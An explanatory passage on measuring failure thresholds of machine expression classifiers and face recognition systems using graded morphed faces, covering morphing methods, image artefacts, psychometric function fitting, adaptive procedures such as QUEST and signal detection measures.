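# Measuring where machine face and expression recognition fails on subtle, graded faces

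## Failure thresholds and graded faces: the basic ideas

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures perception by changing a stimulus in small, known steps and recording how the responses change. Gustav Fechner named the field in 1860, and for most of its history the subjects were people and animals. The same kind of experiment works on a computer program that reads faces. An experimenter can show the program a series of faces that goes from neutral to fully fearful in steps of 10%, and note where the right answers begin. Such experiments measure how weak, mixed or altered a face can be before the program fails. An ordinary test score, such as the percentage of right answers over a large collection of photographs, does not show this.

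### Expression classifiers and face recognition systems

An expression classifier takes a picture of a face and gives a score to each label on a fixed list of emotions. Emotient FACET, a commercial program that Calvo, Fernández-Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions*, ran on computer-blended faces, has eight labels: joy, anger, surprise, fear, disgust, sadness, contempt and neutral. FACET's score *s* for a label is the base-ten logarithm of the odds that the face shows that expression, and a short formula turns it into a probability:

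$p = 1/(1 + 10^{-s})$

A score of 0 means even odds. A score of 1 means odds of ten to one, or about 91%, and a score of −1 means about 9%.

The scores are not yet an answer. Somebody has to choose a readout, the rule that turns a model's internal scores or text into the answer that counts. One simple readout takes the label with the highest score, as RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) did in *PsyPhy*, a framework for running psychophysical experiments on vision software. Another readout reports an emotion only when its score reaches a cut-off, which is a minimum score that people set. Take a face to which FACET gives a fear score of 0.5, or a probability of about 76%. With the cut-off at 0 the program reports fear, and with the cut-off at 1 it does not, although neither the face nor the program has changed. (Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text,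 now rate faces too, and Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, compares their ratings with those of psychology experts.)

A face recognition system, by contrast, compares two faces. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes how the software reduces each image to a set of numbers, called a template, and then turns two templates into a single number, the similarity score. If the score reaches the cut-off, the system reports a match. The system makes a false match when it accepts two different people as one person, and a false non-match when it rejects two images of the same person. A higher cut-off produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

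The cut-off is therefore a matter of policy. NIST (2017), the United States standards institute, plots an algorithm's false match rate against its score so that users can pick a cut-off with a tolerable rate. London's Metropolitan Police has run live face recognition at 0.64 since July 2024 and South Wales Police uses the same figure, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, while Essex Police uses 55, evidently on another scale. In 2024 a review for the Home Office found that a police search system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off, but police forces argued for overturning the order, as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports.

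Engineers usually call this setting a "threshold", as does the international biometrics vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2021). Psychologists use the same word for the stimulus level at which an observer starts to fail, which is measured rather than set. The cut-off affects this failure threshold, because a classifier with a stricter cut-off needs a stronger expression before it reports one.

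### Average accuracy and the failure threshold

Face recognition testers stopped using a single accuracy figure some time ago. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that an algorithm's accuracy cannot be given as one percentage, because the false match rate and the false non-match rate matter separately. In a March 2026 result from one category of NIST's test, an algorithm from the company Iris ID had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The algorithm therefore rejected about 11 in every 1,000 pairs showing the same person, at a cut-off that accepted one in a million pairs showing different people.

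Two rates are better than one percentage, but they are still averages over a collection of images, so an operator cannot learn from them whether the 11 rejected pairs had poor light, an older face or a turned head in common. *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with Apple's launch of Face ID in 2017, when the phone failed to unlock on stage. Outsiders suspected the dark stage, the harsh spotlight or the presenter's polished appearance, while Apple blamed earlier attempts by other people to unlock the phone. Summary statistics could not show which explanation was right, because they do not connect a failure with a condition.

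Part of the difficulty in explaining a program's errors comes from the photographs. RichardWebster and colleagues point out that a picture from the web depends on the light, pose and camera at the moment it was taken, and most of those values are unknown. If a program gets the picture wrong, any of them could be the cause. A psychophysical experiment starts from an image that the program handles well and changes one property by a known amount at each step. The experimenter then plots accuracy against the amount of change. Computer-vision researchers call this plot an item-response curve, and its counterpart in psychology is the psychometric function.

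In an invented example of how much an average can hide, two expression classifiers each receive 500 pictures of fearful faces, 100 at each of five intensities.

| Expression intensity | Classifier A: correct out of 100 | Classifier B: correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 70 |
| 40% | 70 | 70 |
| 60% | 90 | 70 |
| 80% | 100 | 70 |
| 100% | 100 | 90 |
| Average accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| Intensity at which accuracy crosses 75% | 45% | 85% |

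(The last row uses linear interpolation between neighbouring points.) The classifiers have the same average accuracy, but A almost never recognises faint fear and is dependable from about half strength upwards, whereas B is right 70% of the time at nearly every strength and exceeds 75% only when the expression is close to full strength. The average also depends on which pictures the tester collected. A would be more accurate on a set of only full-strength faces (100% against 90%), and B would be more accurate on a set of only the faintest faces (70% against 10%).

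The last row gives each classifier's failure threshold, the stimulus level at which the rate of correct responses crosses a criterion stated in advance, here 75%. RichardWebster and colleagues describe it less formally as the "average point at which subjects start to fail". Failures lie below the threshold for expression intensity but above it for blur or noise, because more blur or noise makes the task harder. The threshold is also a summary with limits, since B has the worse threshold in this example but does far better on the weakest faces. The whole curve is more informative where it is available.

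The 75% criterion is based on how often a guesser would be right. Marneweck, Loftus and Hammond (2013), in *Psychophysical Measures of Sensitivity to Facial Expression of Emotion*, showed 15 young adults two pictures of the same person in quick succession, one neutral and one with a weak expression, and asked which showed the emotion. A guesser would be right 50% of the time, so 75% is midway between guessing and a perfect score. The average threshold was about 8% intensity for happiness, 11% for anger, 14% for disgust and 17% for sadness. In *The effect of acute social stress on the recognition of facial expression*, participants chose among six emotions, so a guesser would be right about 17% of the time, and the same reasoning led to a criterion of 58%. A threshold means very little without its criterion, and thresholds based on different criteria or tasks are not directly comparable.

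### Graded faces

Most stimuli in these experiments are morphs, images that software makes by blending two photographs in chosen proportions. A morph continuum is a series of face images that changes in equal computed steps from one endpoint image to another. An image's morph level is its position on the continuum, given as a percentage of the way from the first endpoint to the second.

A neutral-to-emotion continuum runs from a person's neutral face to the same person's full expression. The morph level gives the expression intensity, which is how far the face has moved from neutral. Marneweck and colleagues used steps of 5%, and Calvo and colleagues used 31 images about 3.3% apart. *A robust method for measuring an individual's sensitivity to facial expressions* argues for using such faces because emotions in daily life vary in strength, so faces of intermediate intensity may be closer to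 what people meet than the full expressions in most photograph sets.

The same percentage step can produce more visible change on one continuum than on another. Marneweck and colleagues note that a happy face typically has an open mouth and extensive changes to the features, while a sad face keeps the mouth closed and changes less. A 5% step towards happiness therefore changes more of the face than a 5% step towards sadness. This may partly explain why happiness had the lowest threshold in their experiment and sadness the highest.

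An emotion-to-emotion continuum has a full expression at each end. In *Modulation of Emotional Category Induced by Temporal Factors in Emotion Recognition*, 21 students judged nine images of one man's face, ranging from fully happy to fully fearful in 12.5% steps, with an even blend in the middle. The main question is which of the two answers is more common, and where along the series that changes, rather than how strong the expression is.

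A person-to-person continuum runs from one individual's face to another's. In *Newly learned categories induce pre-attentive categorical perception of faces*, 30 undergraduates saw nine blends of two faces, spaced 10% apart, and chose which face each blend resembled more. Their answers switched near the midpoint, but familiarity and recent exposure can move this switch. *How familiarity warps representation in the face space* reports that participants were less likely to give an even blend the name of the person they knew better, by 12.6% to 19.8% in one experiment. *Face adaptation aftereffects reveal anterior medial temporal cortex role* reports that exposure to one expression or identity made people more likely to label the blends as the other.

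A displayed expression is what a face shows to observers, as distinct from the emotion the person feels. Whether anyone can infer the feeling from the face is disputed. The "correct" label on a morph is a convention based on its endpoint images.

The convention affects scores. In *Identification of Emotional Facial Expressions*, participants called around 80% of the faces at 10% intensity neutral, and the researchers counted all of those answers as errors. The answers seem reasonable, since a face 10% of the way from neutral to fear is still mostly neutral. The low accuracy at that level reflects how the researchers assigned the labels at least as much as how well people see.

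### Missed, misnamed and false expressions

Gao, Chiesa and colleagues (2014), in *A new approach to measuring individual differences in sensitivity to facial expressions*, separate two errors an observer can make with a weak expression. The observer can miss the expression and take a fearful face for neutral, or detect it but misidentify it and take a fearful face for sad. An accuracy score does not distinguish these errors, because it counts both as wrong answers.

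Gao and colleagues gave 41 young women photographs of neutral faces and of four expressions at 16 intensities. The women sorted the pictures into five toy houses marked happy, sad, fearful, disgusted and neutral. The detection threshold was the intensity at which a participant put half of the pictures into any house other than the neutral one, even if it was the wrong house. Misnaming was the share of those non-neutral answers that named the wrong emotion.

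| Expression | Average detection threshold (intensity) | Share misnamed once detected |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 10.9% | 4% |
| Fear | 12.6% | 15% |
| Disgust | 13.6% | 21% |
| Sadness | 19.9% | 30% |

Fear shows most clearly why noticing an expression should be measured separately from naming it. The participants noticed that a fearful face was not neutral almost as early as they noticed a happy one, but they misnamed it nearly four times as often. An overall accuracy figure for fear would obscure that difference. *Ostracism modulates children's recognition of emotional facial expressions* separates the two measures for the same reason in children's judgements of fear and anger.

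Both errors occur on faces with weak expressions. In *Facial Expression Training Optimises Viewing Strategy in Children and Adults*, 82% of all errors fell on faces at 10% to 30% intensity. In about half of the errors on those faces, participants answered "no emotion". In the rest, they chose the wrong emotion, mistaking fearful faces for sad more often than for happy, and sad faces for fearful more often than for happy.

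The opposite mistake is to name an emotion on a neutral face. *Earthquake Brain*, a study of people's exposure to trauma, scores this separately as the percentage of neutral faces that a participant assigned to an emotion. Without that percentage, a detection threshold can be badly misleading. A classifier that answered "fear" to every picture would detect fear at the lowest intensity tested, but it would be useless. Lowering a program's cut-off has a milder form of the same effect, because the program detects fainter expressions but also reports more expressions on neutral faces. The two-picture task of Marneweck and colleagues largely avoids the problem in people. One of the two faces is always neutral and the participant must choose between them, so a general readiness to see emotion doesn't improve the participant's score.

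The answer options determine which of these errors a test can record. Calvo and colleagues gave their 96 human observers six keys, one for each emotion and none for neutral, so observers could not report seeing no expression. The only error they could make was to name the wrong emotion, and this was common even though every clip ended in a full expression. Observers named fear correctly 68.6% of the time and called it surprise 18.5% of the time.

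## How graded faces are made

Image morphing blends the shapes of two photographs as well as their colours. Blending only the colours of a neutral and a smiling photograph produces two faint mouths in slightly different places, whereas a weak smile needs one mouth with its corners slightly raised. A morphing program therefore brings the two mouths to the same position before it mixes the colours.

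### Morphing two photographs step by step

The usual method starts with landmarks, which are points that mark the same feature in both photographs, such as the corner of an eye or the edge of a lip. Software can find them, but in *Reflection Analysis for Face Morphing Attack Detection* (2018) the researchers still added and moved some by hand to prevent visible errors. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists the remaining steps for blending two people's faces, and these steps are the same for two expressions of one person.

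The program first works out where each landmark belongs in the new image. Let *a* be the morph level written as a proportion, so that *a* is 0 at the first endpoint and 1 at the second. A landmark at position $P_1$ in the first photograph and $P_2$ in the second goes to

$P_a = (1 - a)P_1 + aP_2$

Suppose that one corner of the mouth is 100 pixels from the left edge and 200 from the top in the neutral photograph, and at 90 and 190 in the full smile. At *a* = 0.3 its new position is

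$x = 0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 90 = 97$

$y = 0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 190 = 197$

Next, the program warps both photographs. It joins the landmarks into a mesh of triangles, usually by Delaunay triangulation, which avoids long, thin triangles. It then stretches each triangle in each photograph to fit its counterpart in the new mesh. Every point inside a triangle keeps its position relative to the three corners, so a mole at the centre of a triangle stays at the centre. Both photographs now have the same shape, 30% of the way from neutral to smiling, with the corner of the mouth at (97, 197).

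Finally the program blends the two warped images, $I_1$ and $I_2$, pixel by pixel:

$I_a = (1 - a)I_1 + aI_2$

On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the pixel at the corner of the mouth might be 150 in the warped neutral image and 90 in the warped smile, where the cheek casts a shadow. The morph's pixel is then 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 90 = 132. In a colour image, the program does this calculation separately for red, green and blue.

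Repeating the procedure at regular values of *a* produces the continuum. Values above 1 exaggerate the expression. *Nonlinear transduction of emotional facial expression* (Gray, Flack and colleagues, 2020) used faces at 144% (*a* = 1.44), which would move the mouth corner in the example past its position in the real smile, to about (86, 186).

A continuum between two emotions can take two routes. One blends an angry photograph directly with a happy one. The other goes from angry to neutral and then from neutral to happy, so that no image mixes two expressions. Vikhanova, Mareschal and Tibber (2022), in *Emotion recognition bias depends on stimulus morphing strategy*, morphed the same 20 actors both ways, and the same 136 people (the final sample) judged whether each face looked happy or angry. On the direct route, the point of subjective equality, where people choose the two answers equally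 often, was about 48% happy, so people were slightly inclined to call an even blend happy. On the route through neutral, the bias reversed. The point was 8% of the way from neutral to happy, so people tended to call a neutral face angry.

Vikhanova and colleagues suggest that even a trace of a smile in a direct blend may attract attention and determine the answer. Katebi, Ghafari and Ghafari (2026) morphed through a neutral face to make *STEMorph*, a new set of 198 angry-to-happy faces, because a direct blend combines the tightened brow of anger with the raised mouth corners of a smile, which can look uncanny rather than ambiguous. They acknowledge that the neutral route may make the middle of the continuum less ambiguous. A person or a classifier is therefore unlikely to switch from "angry" to "happy" at the same percentage on both kinds of morph.

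### Rendered, recorded and generated faces

FaceGen Modeller, a program that renders three-dimensional heads, grades an expression without blending photographs. The experimenter sets the strength of individual muscle movements by number, on a head model that draws on laser scans of real people. *Working Memory Maintenance Modulates Serial Dependence Effects of Perceived Emotional Expression* used one male face with 25 strengths of happiness and 25 of sadness, in steps of 4%. Light, pose, skin and background can stay identical across such a series, and the images have no blending artifacts. However, a classifier trained on photographs may do badly on rendered skin whatever the expression, and how lifelike the face looks at 40% depends on the program's rules for producing it.

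Recordings of weak expressions show real faces but don't provide exact intensity levels. Wingenbach, Ashwin and Brosnan (2016), in *Validation of the Amsterdam Dynamic Facial Expression Set*, started with films of 12 people whose faces went from neutral to a full expression. From each film they chose three end frames, at low, intermediate and high intensity, and kept the 25 frames before each one. Every clip therefore lasts 1.04 seconds and preserves the order and speed of the original facial movements.

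The amount of facial movement at each end frame was a matter of judgement. When 30 people rated the clips' intensity from 0 to 100%, the three levels averaged 42%, 55% and 66%, and neutral faces averaged 9%. The step from neutral to low was about two and a half times as large as the step from low to intermediate, and an experiment with these clips cannot locate a threshold between neutral and low. A clip that ends early also shows its expression for less time, because more of its frames are neutral. Wingenbach and colleagues ran a second study with standardised display times, and the low-intensity clips were still the hardest to recognise.

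*A Novel Dynamic Morphed Stimuli Set to Assess Sensitivity to Identity* describes a compromise between morphs and recordings. The researchers took 13 frames from a film of an expression and morphed the first, neutral frame with each later frame. In a 30% version, each frame would contain 30% of the movement the person had made by that moment, so a brow that moved before the mouth in the film still does. The images are still blends, though, and have the faults that blending causes.

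Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing random noise in small steps, offer a different kind of control. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered one towards faces that an expression classifier could not clearly assign to one of two emotions, such as anger and fear, then asked people to name the expressions. The steering acted on a numerical summary of the image, from which a second model drew the picture. The second model added so much randomness that the researchers kept a picture only if the classifier's values for both emotions were above the 75th percentile for a standard collection of face photographs.

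The generated faces look more natural than many synthetic stimuli, but they have no morph level. Two pictures may differ in the person, hair and lighting as well as the expression, so an experimenter cannot plot answers against a known amount of change. The faces were also chosen because a classifier was uncertain about them, so that uncertainty cannot be used to test the same classifier.

Morphs and rendered faces are the practical choices for measuring a failure threshold, because only they come in small computed steps. Recordings are more useful for checking whether a result from morphs also holds for real movement.

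### Faults that can create a false threshold

A fault in the images does the most harm when it grows or shrinks with the morph level, because the experimenter may then think the expression changed the answers when the image processing did.

**Ghosting** is a double edge or a see-through copy of a feature. It appears where the warp has failed to align matching structures, such as nostrils of different shapes (*Towards Better Morphed Face Images without Ghosting Artifacts*, 2023), and where there are no landmarks. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports noticeable ghosts from two common free programs, which simply average everything outside the area that the landmarks cover. A program with 189 landmarks aligned the faces better but still left ghosts around the hair and neck.

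Morphing between expressions adds another problem when only one image shows teeth. The teeth in an open smile have nothing to align with in a closed neutral mouth, so a 30% morph may contain teeth at 30% strength. A classifier could mistake these for an open mouth and label the face happy at too low a morph level. Katebi and colleagues avoided the problem by using only closed-mouth photographs, so their set cannot represent open-mouthed expressions. They also used a neural network to cut the face out of each image separately, without hair or ears. Gray and colleagues covered the same areas with a soft-edged oval mask. To address ghosts inside the face, *Towards Better Morphed Face Images without Ghosting Artifacts* proposes an extra step between warping and blending that finds a small shift for each pixel so that the structures line up.

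**Smoothing** is harder to see. Fine camera grain differs at random from one photograph to the next, and averaging two photographs cancels part of it. If the grain is equally strong in both and unrelated between them, the share that remains at morph level *a* is

$\sqrt{(1-a)^2 + a^2}$

That is 100% at either endpoint, 76% at *a* = 0.3 and 71% at *a* = 0.5. Pores and fine wrinkles that do not line up fade in a similar way, and the warp blurs the image a little more. The face therefore becomes smoother as it becomes more expressive from 0% to 50%, where many failure thresholds lie. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, which concerns the unease that almost-human faces can cause, warns that ghosting and blurring are both likely to occur in the middle of a continuum, where the images are the most heavily processed. It recommends using several continua, and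 endpoints with similar geometry.

Repeating a test with a second morphing program is a good way to check whether landmark placement affects the results. In *A robust method for measuring an individual's sensitivity to facial expressions*, 11 people judged morphs from a program with at least 29 landmarks, and nine others judged morphs of the same faces from a program with 189. The average threshold for happiness was 8% intensity with the first program and 7% with the second, and for fear it was 14% with both. Careless landmark placement evidently did not produce these thresholds. The agreement is weaker evidence about the effect of smoothing, because both programs smooth the face when they blend pixels.

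To isolate smoothing, an experimenter can apply matched blending to images without a change of expression. Two neutral photographs of the same person, taken moments apart and morphed at *a* = 0.3, go through the same warp and the same averaging as a 30% fearful face, but contain no fear. If a classifier gives this blend a higher fear score than it gives either original, the processing is responsible for the difference. Two photographs of the full expression make a second control, which reveals whether smoothing lowers the score of an expression that the classifier would otherwise recognise. (The 0% and 100% images in the experiment should go through the same processing too, or they will be sharper than their neighbours.)

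**All features move at once** in a morph because the formula applies one value of *a* to the whole face. A person who becomes angry may tighten the brow before moving the mouth, but a 50% morph shows half of each movement. Wingenbach and colleagues point out that muscles start moving at different times and reach their peak at different speeds, and that it is unclear whether the movements in a morphed sequence are anatomically possible. A classifier that relies mostly on the brow could therefore seem less sensitive on morphs than it is on real faces in early anger. Testing it on recordings of weak expressions would check this directly. Recordings have no morph level, so a fair comparison uses morphs and recordings that people have rated as equally intense.

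**Endpoints of unequal strength** distort comparisons between continua, because 100% is only as strong as the photograph used. In an invented example, people rate one actor's full fear at 4 out of 10 and another's at 8, and a classifier reports fear only at a strength of 2 or more. If rated strength rises evenly from 0 with the morph level, the threshold is 50% on the first continuum and 25% on the second, although the classifier is equally sensitive on both. Researchers can reduce this problem by having people rate the endpoint photographs and choosing pairs with similar ratings. In *A robust method for measuring an individual's sensitivity to facial expressions*, the happy and fearful endpoints had the same average rating, 4.25, but happiness still had the lower threshold. Unequal ratings can't explain that difference, but it might arise because a happy face changes more extensively.

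Equal steps in morph level can look unequal, and can change the image by unequal amounts. The human response to expression intensity is nonlinear, so a 10% step can be hard to see at one point on the continuum and obvious at another. Gray and colleagues tested whether their images added to this nonlinearity. They measured the average difference in pixel brightness between morphs and the difference in Fourier amplitudes, which describe how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains at each orientation. Neither measure rose linearly with morph level. The departure from linearity was mild for pixels and much larger for the Fourier measure, and both measures changed most steeply below 15%. When the researchers repeated their analysis with these measures in place of morph level, the human response was still nonlinear.

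One can do the same for a classifier by plotting its answers once against the morph level and once against the pixel difference. A jump that appears in the first plot but not the second probably comes from the images. Human ratings provide the corresponding check on how large the steps look to people. Katebi and colleagues had 50 people rate their nine-step continuum from 1 for angriest to 9 for happiest, and the ratings rose by about 0.74 points per step on average. Because this figure comes from a straight-line fit, it doesn't show whether the steps looked equally large.

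### Why a classifier may respond to artefacts that people ignore

The early change in the images is mostly harmless in experiments on people. Gray and colleagues found that their participants were at chance with morphs of up to 12%, so the pixel changes at those levels did not help them. The researchers also turned some faces upside down, which leaves every pixel difference the same size but makes an expression harder to read. Accuracy in picking out the sequence with an expressive face fell from 66% to 59%. If people had been comparing brightness or sharpness, their accuracy should have stayed the same.

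A classifier calculates its scores from pixel values, and training adjusts it to use whatever separates the labels in its training photographs, which may include sharpness, contrast or the depth of fine wrinkles. Those photographs probably included few blended faces, so the classifier is unlikely to have learned to ignore a faint double edge. A change in sharpness between the 0% and 10% blends could therefore shift its fear score even when no person notices a difference. Equalising brightness and contrast only partly helps. *A uniform human multimodal dataset for emotion perception and judgment* describes fear-to-happy morphs processed with SHINE, a toolbox that matches images on brightness, contrast and overall spatial pattern, but images matched in this way can still differ in details such as a faint double edge beside the mouth.

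Research on detecting passport photographs that blend two people assumes that software can pick up such traces. *Reflection Analysis for Face Morphing Attack Detection*, for example, looks for evidence of blending in reflections on the eyes and nose. However, these detectors learn or apply a rule for finding blends. An expression classifier is not designed to find them, so any sensitivity it has to blending would be accidental and could differ between models.

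Experiments with deliberately altered images also suggest that a network can respond to something people overlook. In their review of earlier work, Deng and colleagues cite a finding that the small alterations typically designed to change a network's answer have no effect on human perception. They also cite experiments in which such alterations swayed people as well as networks. Even the clearest cases prove only that a network can respond this way, because the researchers searched for alterations that would fool it. Morphing artefacts are a by-product, so they may raise a classifier's scores, lower them or leave them unchanged.

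Experimenters therefore have to measure the effect for each classifier, and the upside-down test is a poor way to do it. A network trained on upright faces may fail on upside-down ones for reasons unrelated to blending. Blends of two neutral photographs are more informative, and experimenters can make one for every morph level. If the fear score stays flat along that control series and rises along the real one, blending alone does not explain the rise.

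## How a threshold is measured in a person and in a classifier

People answer inconsistently when an expression is faint. Someone who sees the same weak smile 40 times may notice it only 30 times. Psychologists therefore collect many answers at each level of intensity and fit a curve to the proportion of trials on which people noticed the expression. A classifier normally gives the same answer all 40 times, so most steps of this procedure must be adapted for it.

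### The psychometric function

Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give a common equation for the curve:

$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)F(x)$

Here *x* is the stimulus level, such as expression intensity, and ψ(*x*) is the probability of a correct answer. *F* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and describes how well the observer sees the expression. The guess rate γ is the probability of a correct answer when there is nothing to see, which is 0.5 with two options. The lapse rate λ covers errors that happen at any expression intensity, such as when the observer blinks. The curve starts at γ and levels off at 1 − λ.

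A popular choice for *F* is the Weibull function, which has a scale α and a shape β:

$F(x) = 1 - e^{-(x/\alpha)^\beta}$

Suppose a hypothetical observer has γ = 0.5, λ = 0.02, a scale of 30% intensity and a shape of 3. At 15% intensity, $(15/30)^3$ is 0.125, so *F* is 0.118 and ψ is 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.118, or about 56%.

| Expression intensity | *F* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
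| 15% | 0.12 | 56% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 80% |
| 45% | 0.97 | 96% |
| 60% | 1.00 | 98% |

To find the threshold, the experimenter solves the equation for intensity. A score of 75% requires *F* = 0.25/0.48 = 0.521, and the Weibull function reaches that value at 27% intensity. The slope is the steepness of the curve at the threshold. When the slope is steep, a small increase in intensity takes the observer from near-guessing to near-certainty.

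If the same observer chooses among six emotions, the guess rate drops to 1/6. With *F* and λ unchanged, the 75% threshold rises to 32%, although the observer sees as well as before. Using the 58% criterion for six options returns the threshold to 27%.

The scale in this example (30%) differs from the 75% threshold (27%), but the two are easy to confuse because software often labels the scale "threshold". Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions* fits one set of answers with the Weibull function and a close relative, the Quick function. The two fitted curves are identical, but the scale is 0.0594 in the Weibull fit and 0.0402 in the Quick fit. This is because the Weibull function equals 0.632 when *x* equals its scale, while the Quick function equals 0.5. A published scale value is therefore of little use unless the researchers name the function.

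Both functions equal zero when *x* is zero, so they suit continua on which 0% means no expression. A continuum from anger to happiness has no such point, so researchers usually fit a logistic or cumulative normal curve to the proportion of "happy" answers. The point of subjective equality is where that curve crosses 50%.

Ignoring lapses can distort a fit. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who completes 50 trials at each of six levels. At the strongest level, the observer makes no errors until the last trial, then blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers the score from 100% to 98%. If the experimenter has fixed λ at zero, that one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560.

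The cause is the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. For the invented observer above, an error at 60% intensity would have a probability of about 1 in 6,000 if λ were zero, so a single error would shift the fit towards a much flatter curve. With λ at 0.02, the probability is 1 in 50, and one error changes the fit little. Wichmann and Hill therefore let the program estimate λ within a narrow range, from 0 to 0.06, and the slope in their example was then 1.062.

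Collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem. As the number of trials grew in their simulations, the bias from fixing λ at zero stayed about the same while the random error shrank, so the wrong value looked increasingly certain. They also found that 120 trials were too few for reliable thresholds and slopes with some choices of stimulus levels, even when the program estimated λ.

### Choosing which levels to show

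In a forced-choice task, the observer must pick an option on every trial, guessing when unsure. With two options, the experimenter knows the guess rate in advance. In a yes-no task ("is this face fearful?"), the guess rate depends on how willing the observer is to say yes.

The simplest way to choose the levels is the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter fixes them beforehand and shows each one many times in random order. Marneweck and colleagues used seven intensities from 5% to 35%, with 40 trials at each, and a participant could complete the 280 trials for one emotion in about 12 minutes. However, fixed levels may not suit everyone. Across all their tasks, the researchers could not obtain a threshold and slope in 11 of 180 cases, because the levels missed part of the curve or the curve fitted badly. Some participants scored 75% or better even on the weakest face. *A robust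 method for measuring an individual’s sensitivity to facial expressions* dealt with this by preparing morphs in 2% steps and choosing seven levels for each participant.

Adaptive methods choose each level based on the answers so far. A basic staircase lowers the intensity after a correct answer and raises it after an error. King-Smith and colleagues (1994) explain in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* that this saves time because levels close to the threshold narrow down its position, whereas a level at which the observer is always right shows only that the threshold is somewhere below it.

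QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, is a more efficient adaptive method. It keeps a probability for every possible threshold and updates them all after each answer. As a simplified example, suppose an observer's threshold in a two-option task can only be 10%, 20% or 30% intensity, and the experimenter gives these values starting probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The program shows a face at 20%. An observer with a threshold of 10% would be right 95% of the time on this face, one with a threshold of 20% would be right 75% of the time, and one with a threshold of 30% would be right 60% of the time.

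If the observer gets it wrong, the program multiplies each starting probability by the chance of an error:

- 10%: 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125
- 20%: 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125
- 30%: 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.100

Dividing by the total gives new probabilities of 0.05, 0.53 and 0.42. The mean threshold, weighted by these probabilities, is about 24%, so the next face is a little stronger. After a correct answer the mean would have moved only to about 19%, because it may have been a lucky guess. The program repeats this for a set number of trials or until the probability is concentrated around one value.

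The original version of QUEST shows the next stimulus at the most probable threshold. In simulations by King-Smith and colleagues, using the mean instead gave more precise results. QUEST also assumes that the curve has the same shape under all conditions when intensity is on a logarithmic scale, and that the threshold does not change during the test. Using faces of different people can break these assumptions, because one person's fear may be easier to read than another's at the same level.

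In *Quantifying individual recognition sensitivity to static and dynamic facial expressions*, Stacchi, Poncet and colleagues (2026) tested whether QUEST reaches a stable estimate despite this. They asked 100 young adults to name six expressions on the faces of eight people, with 80 trials per expression. The expressions were at full strength, but the program scrambled part of each image's structure, so the thresholds measure how much intact structure people needed, not morph levels. For each expression, it took an average of 20 to 26 trials for the estimate to become stable, defined as rising or falling by no more than 2% over four successive trials.

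An estimate can stabilise before it is accurate. In most conditions the early estimates did not differ significantly from those after all 80 trials, but the statistically significant correlations between the two ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 among the young adults. Stopping after about 20 trials therefore seems reasonable for a group average but riskier for one person. Stacchi and colleagues also tried criteria of 44% and 58% correct. They analysed only the lower one because, in half of the conditions, the higher one gave significantly more participants an estimated threshold above 100%, which no image could reach.

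### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory explains why a yes-no score can mislead. It assumes that every face gives the observer some internal evidence for fear, and that the amount varies from trial to trial. Fearful faces produce more evidence on average than neutral ones, but the two ranges overlap. The observer says "fearful" whenever the evidence passes a point that textbooks call the criterion. This point is the human counterpart of a program's cut-off, and is different from the 75% criterion of a threshold.

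The experimenter needs two proportions to work out what is going on. The hit rate *H* is the share of fearful faces that the observer calls fearful, and the false alarm rate *FA* is the share of neutral faces that the observer calls fearful. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1). Suppose that Anna calls 84% of the weak fearful faces fearful and also 50% of the neutral ones. Ben calls 50% of the weak fearful faces fearful and 16% of the neutral ones. Anna appears much better at noticing fear, but *d′* is 1 for both of them. She is simply readier to say "fearful". The measure of that readiness is

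$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(FA)]$

which is −0.5 for Anna and +0.5 for Ben.

The theory predicts that both would be right about 76% of the time in a two-picture task, where a general readiness to see fear does not help. An observer may still favour the first picture, so experimenters randomise the order.

The same calculation works for a classifier, with faces in place of trials. Lowering its cut-off for fear makes it respond less like Ben and more like Anna. The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width, which may be wrong for a classifier's scores. Another measure avoids that assumption. It is the proportion of all possible pairs of a fearful and a neutral face in which the fearful face has the higher fear score. Engineers call this proportion the area under the ROC curve, the plot of hit rate against false alarm rate at every cut-off.

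### What changes when the observer is a classifier

An ordinary classifier is deterministic, so the same image file always produces the same scores. On one actor's continuum from neutral to fear, it may label every morph up to 37% fear as "neutral" and every morph from 38% onwards as "fear". Its accuracy plotted against morph level is then a step from 0 to 100%, and showing each image 40 times would not change it.

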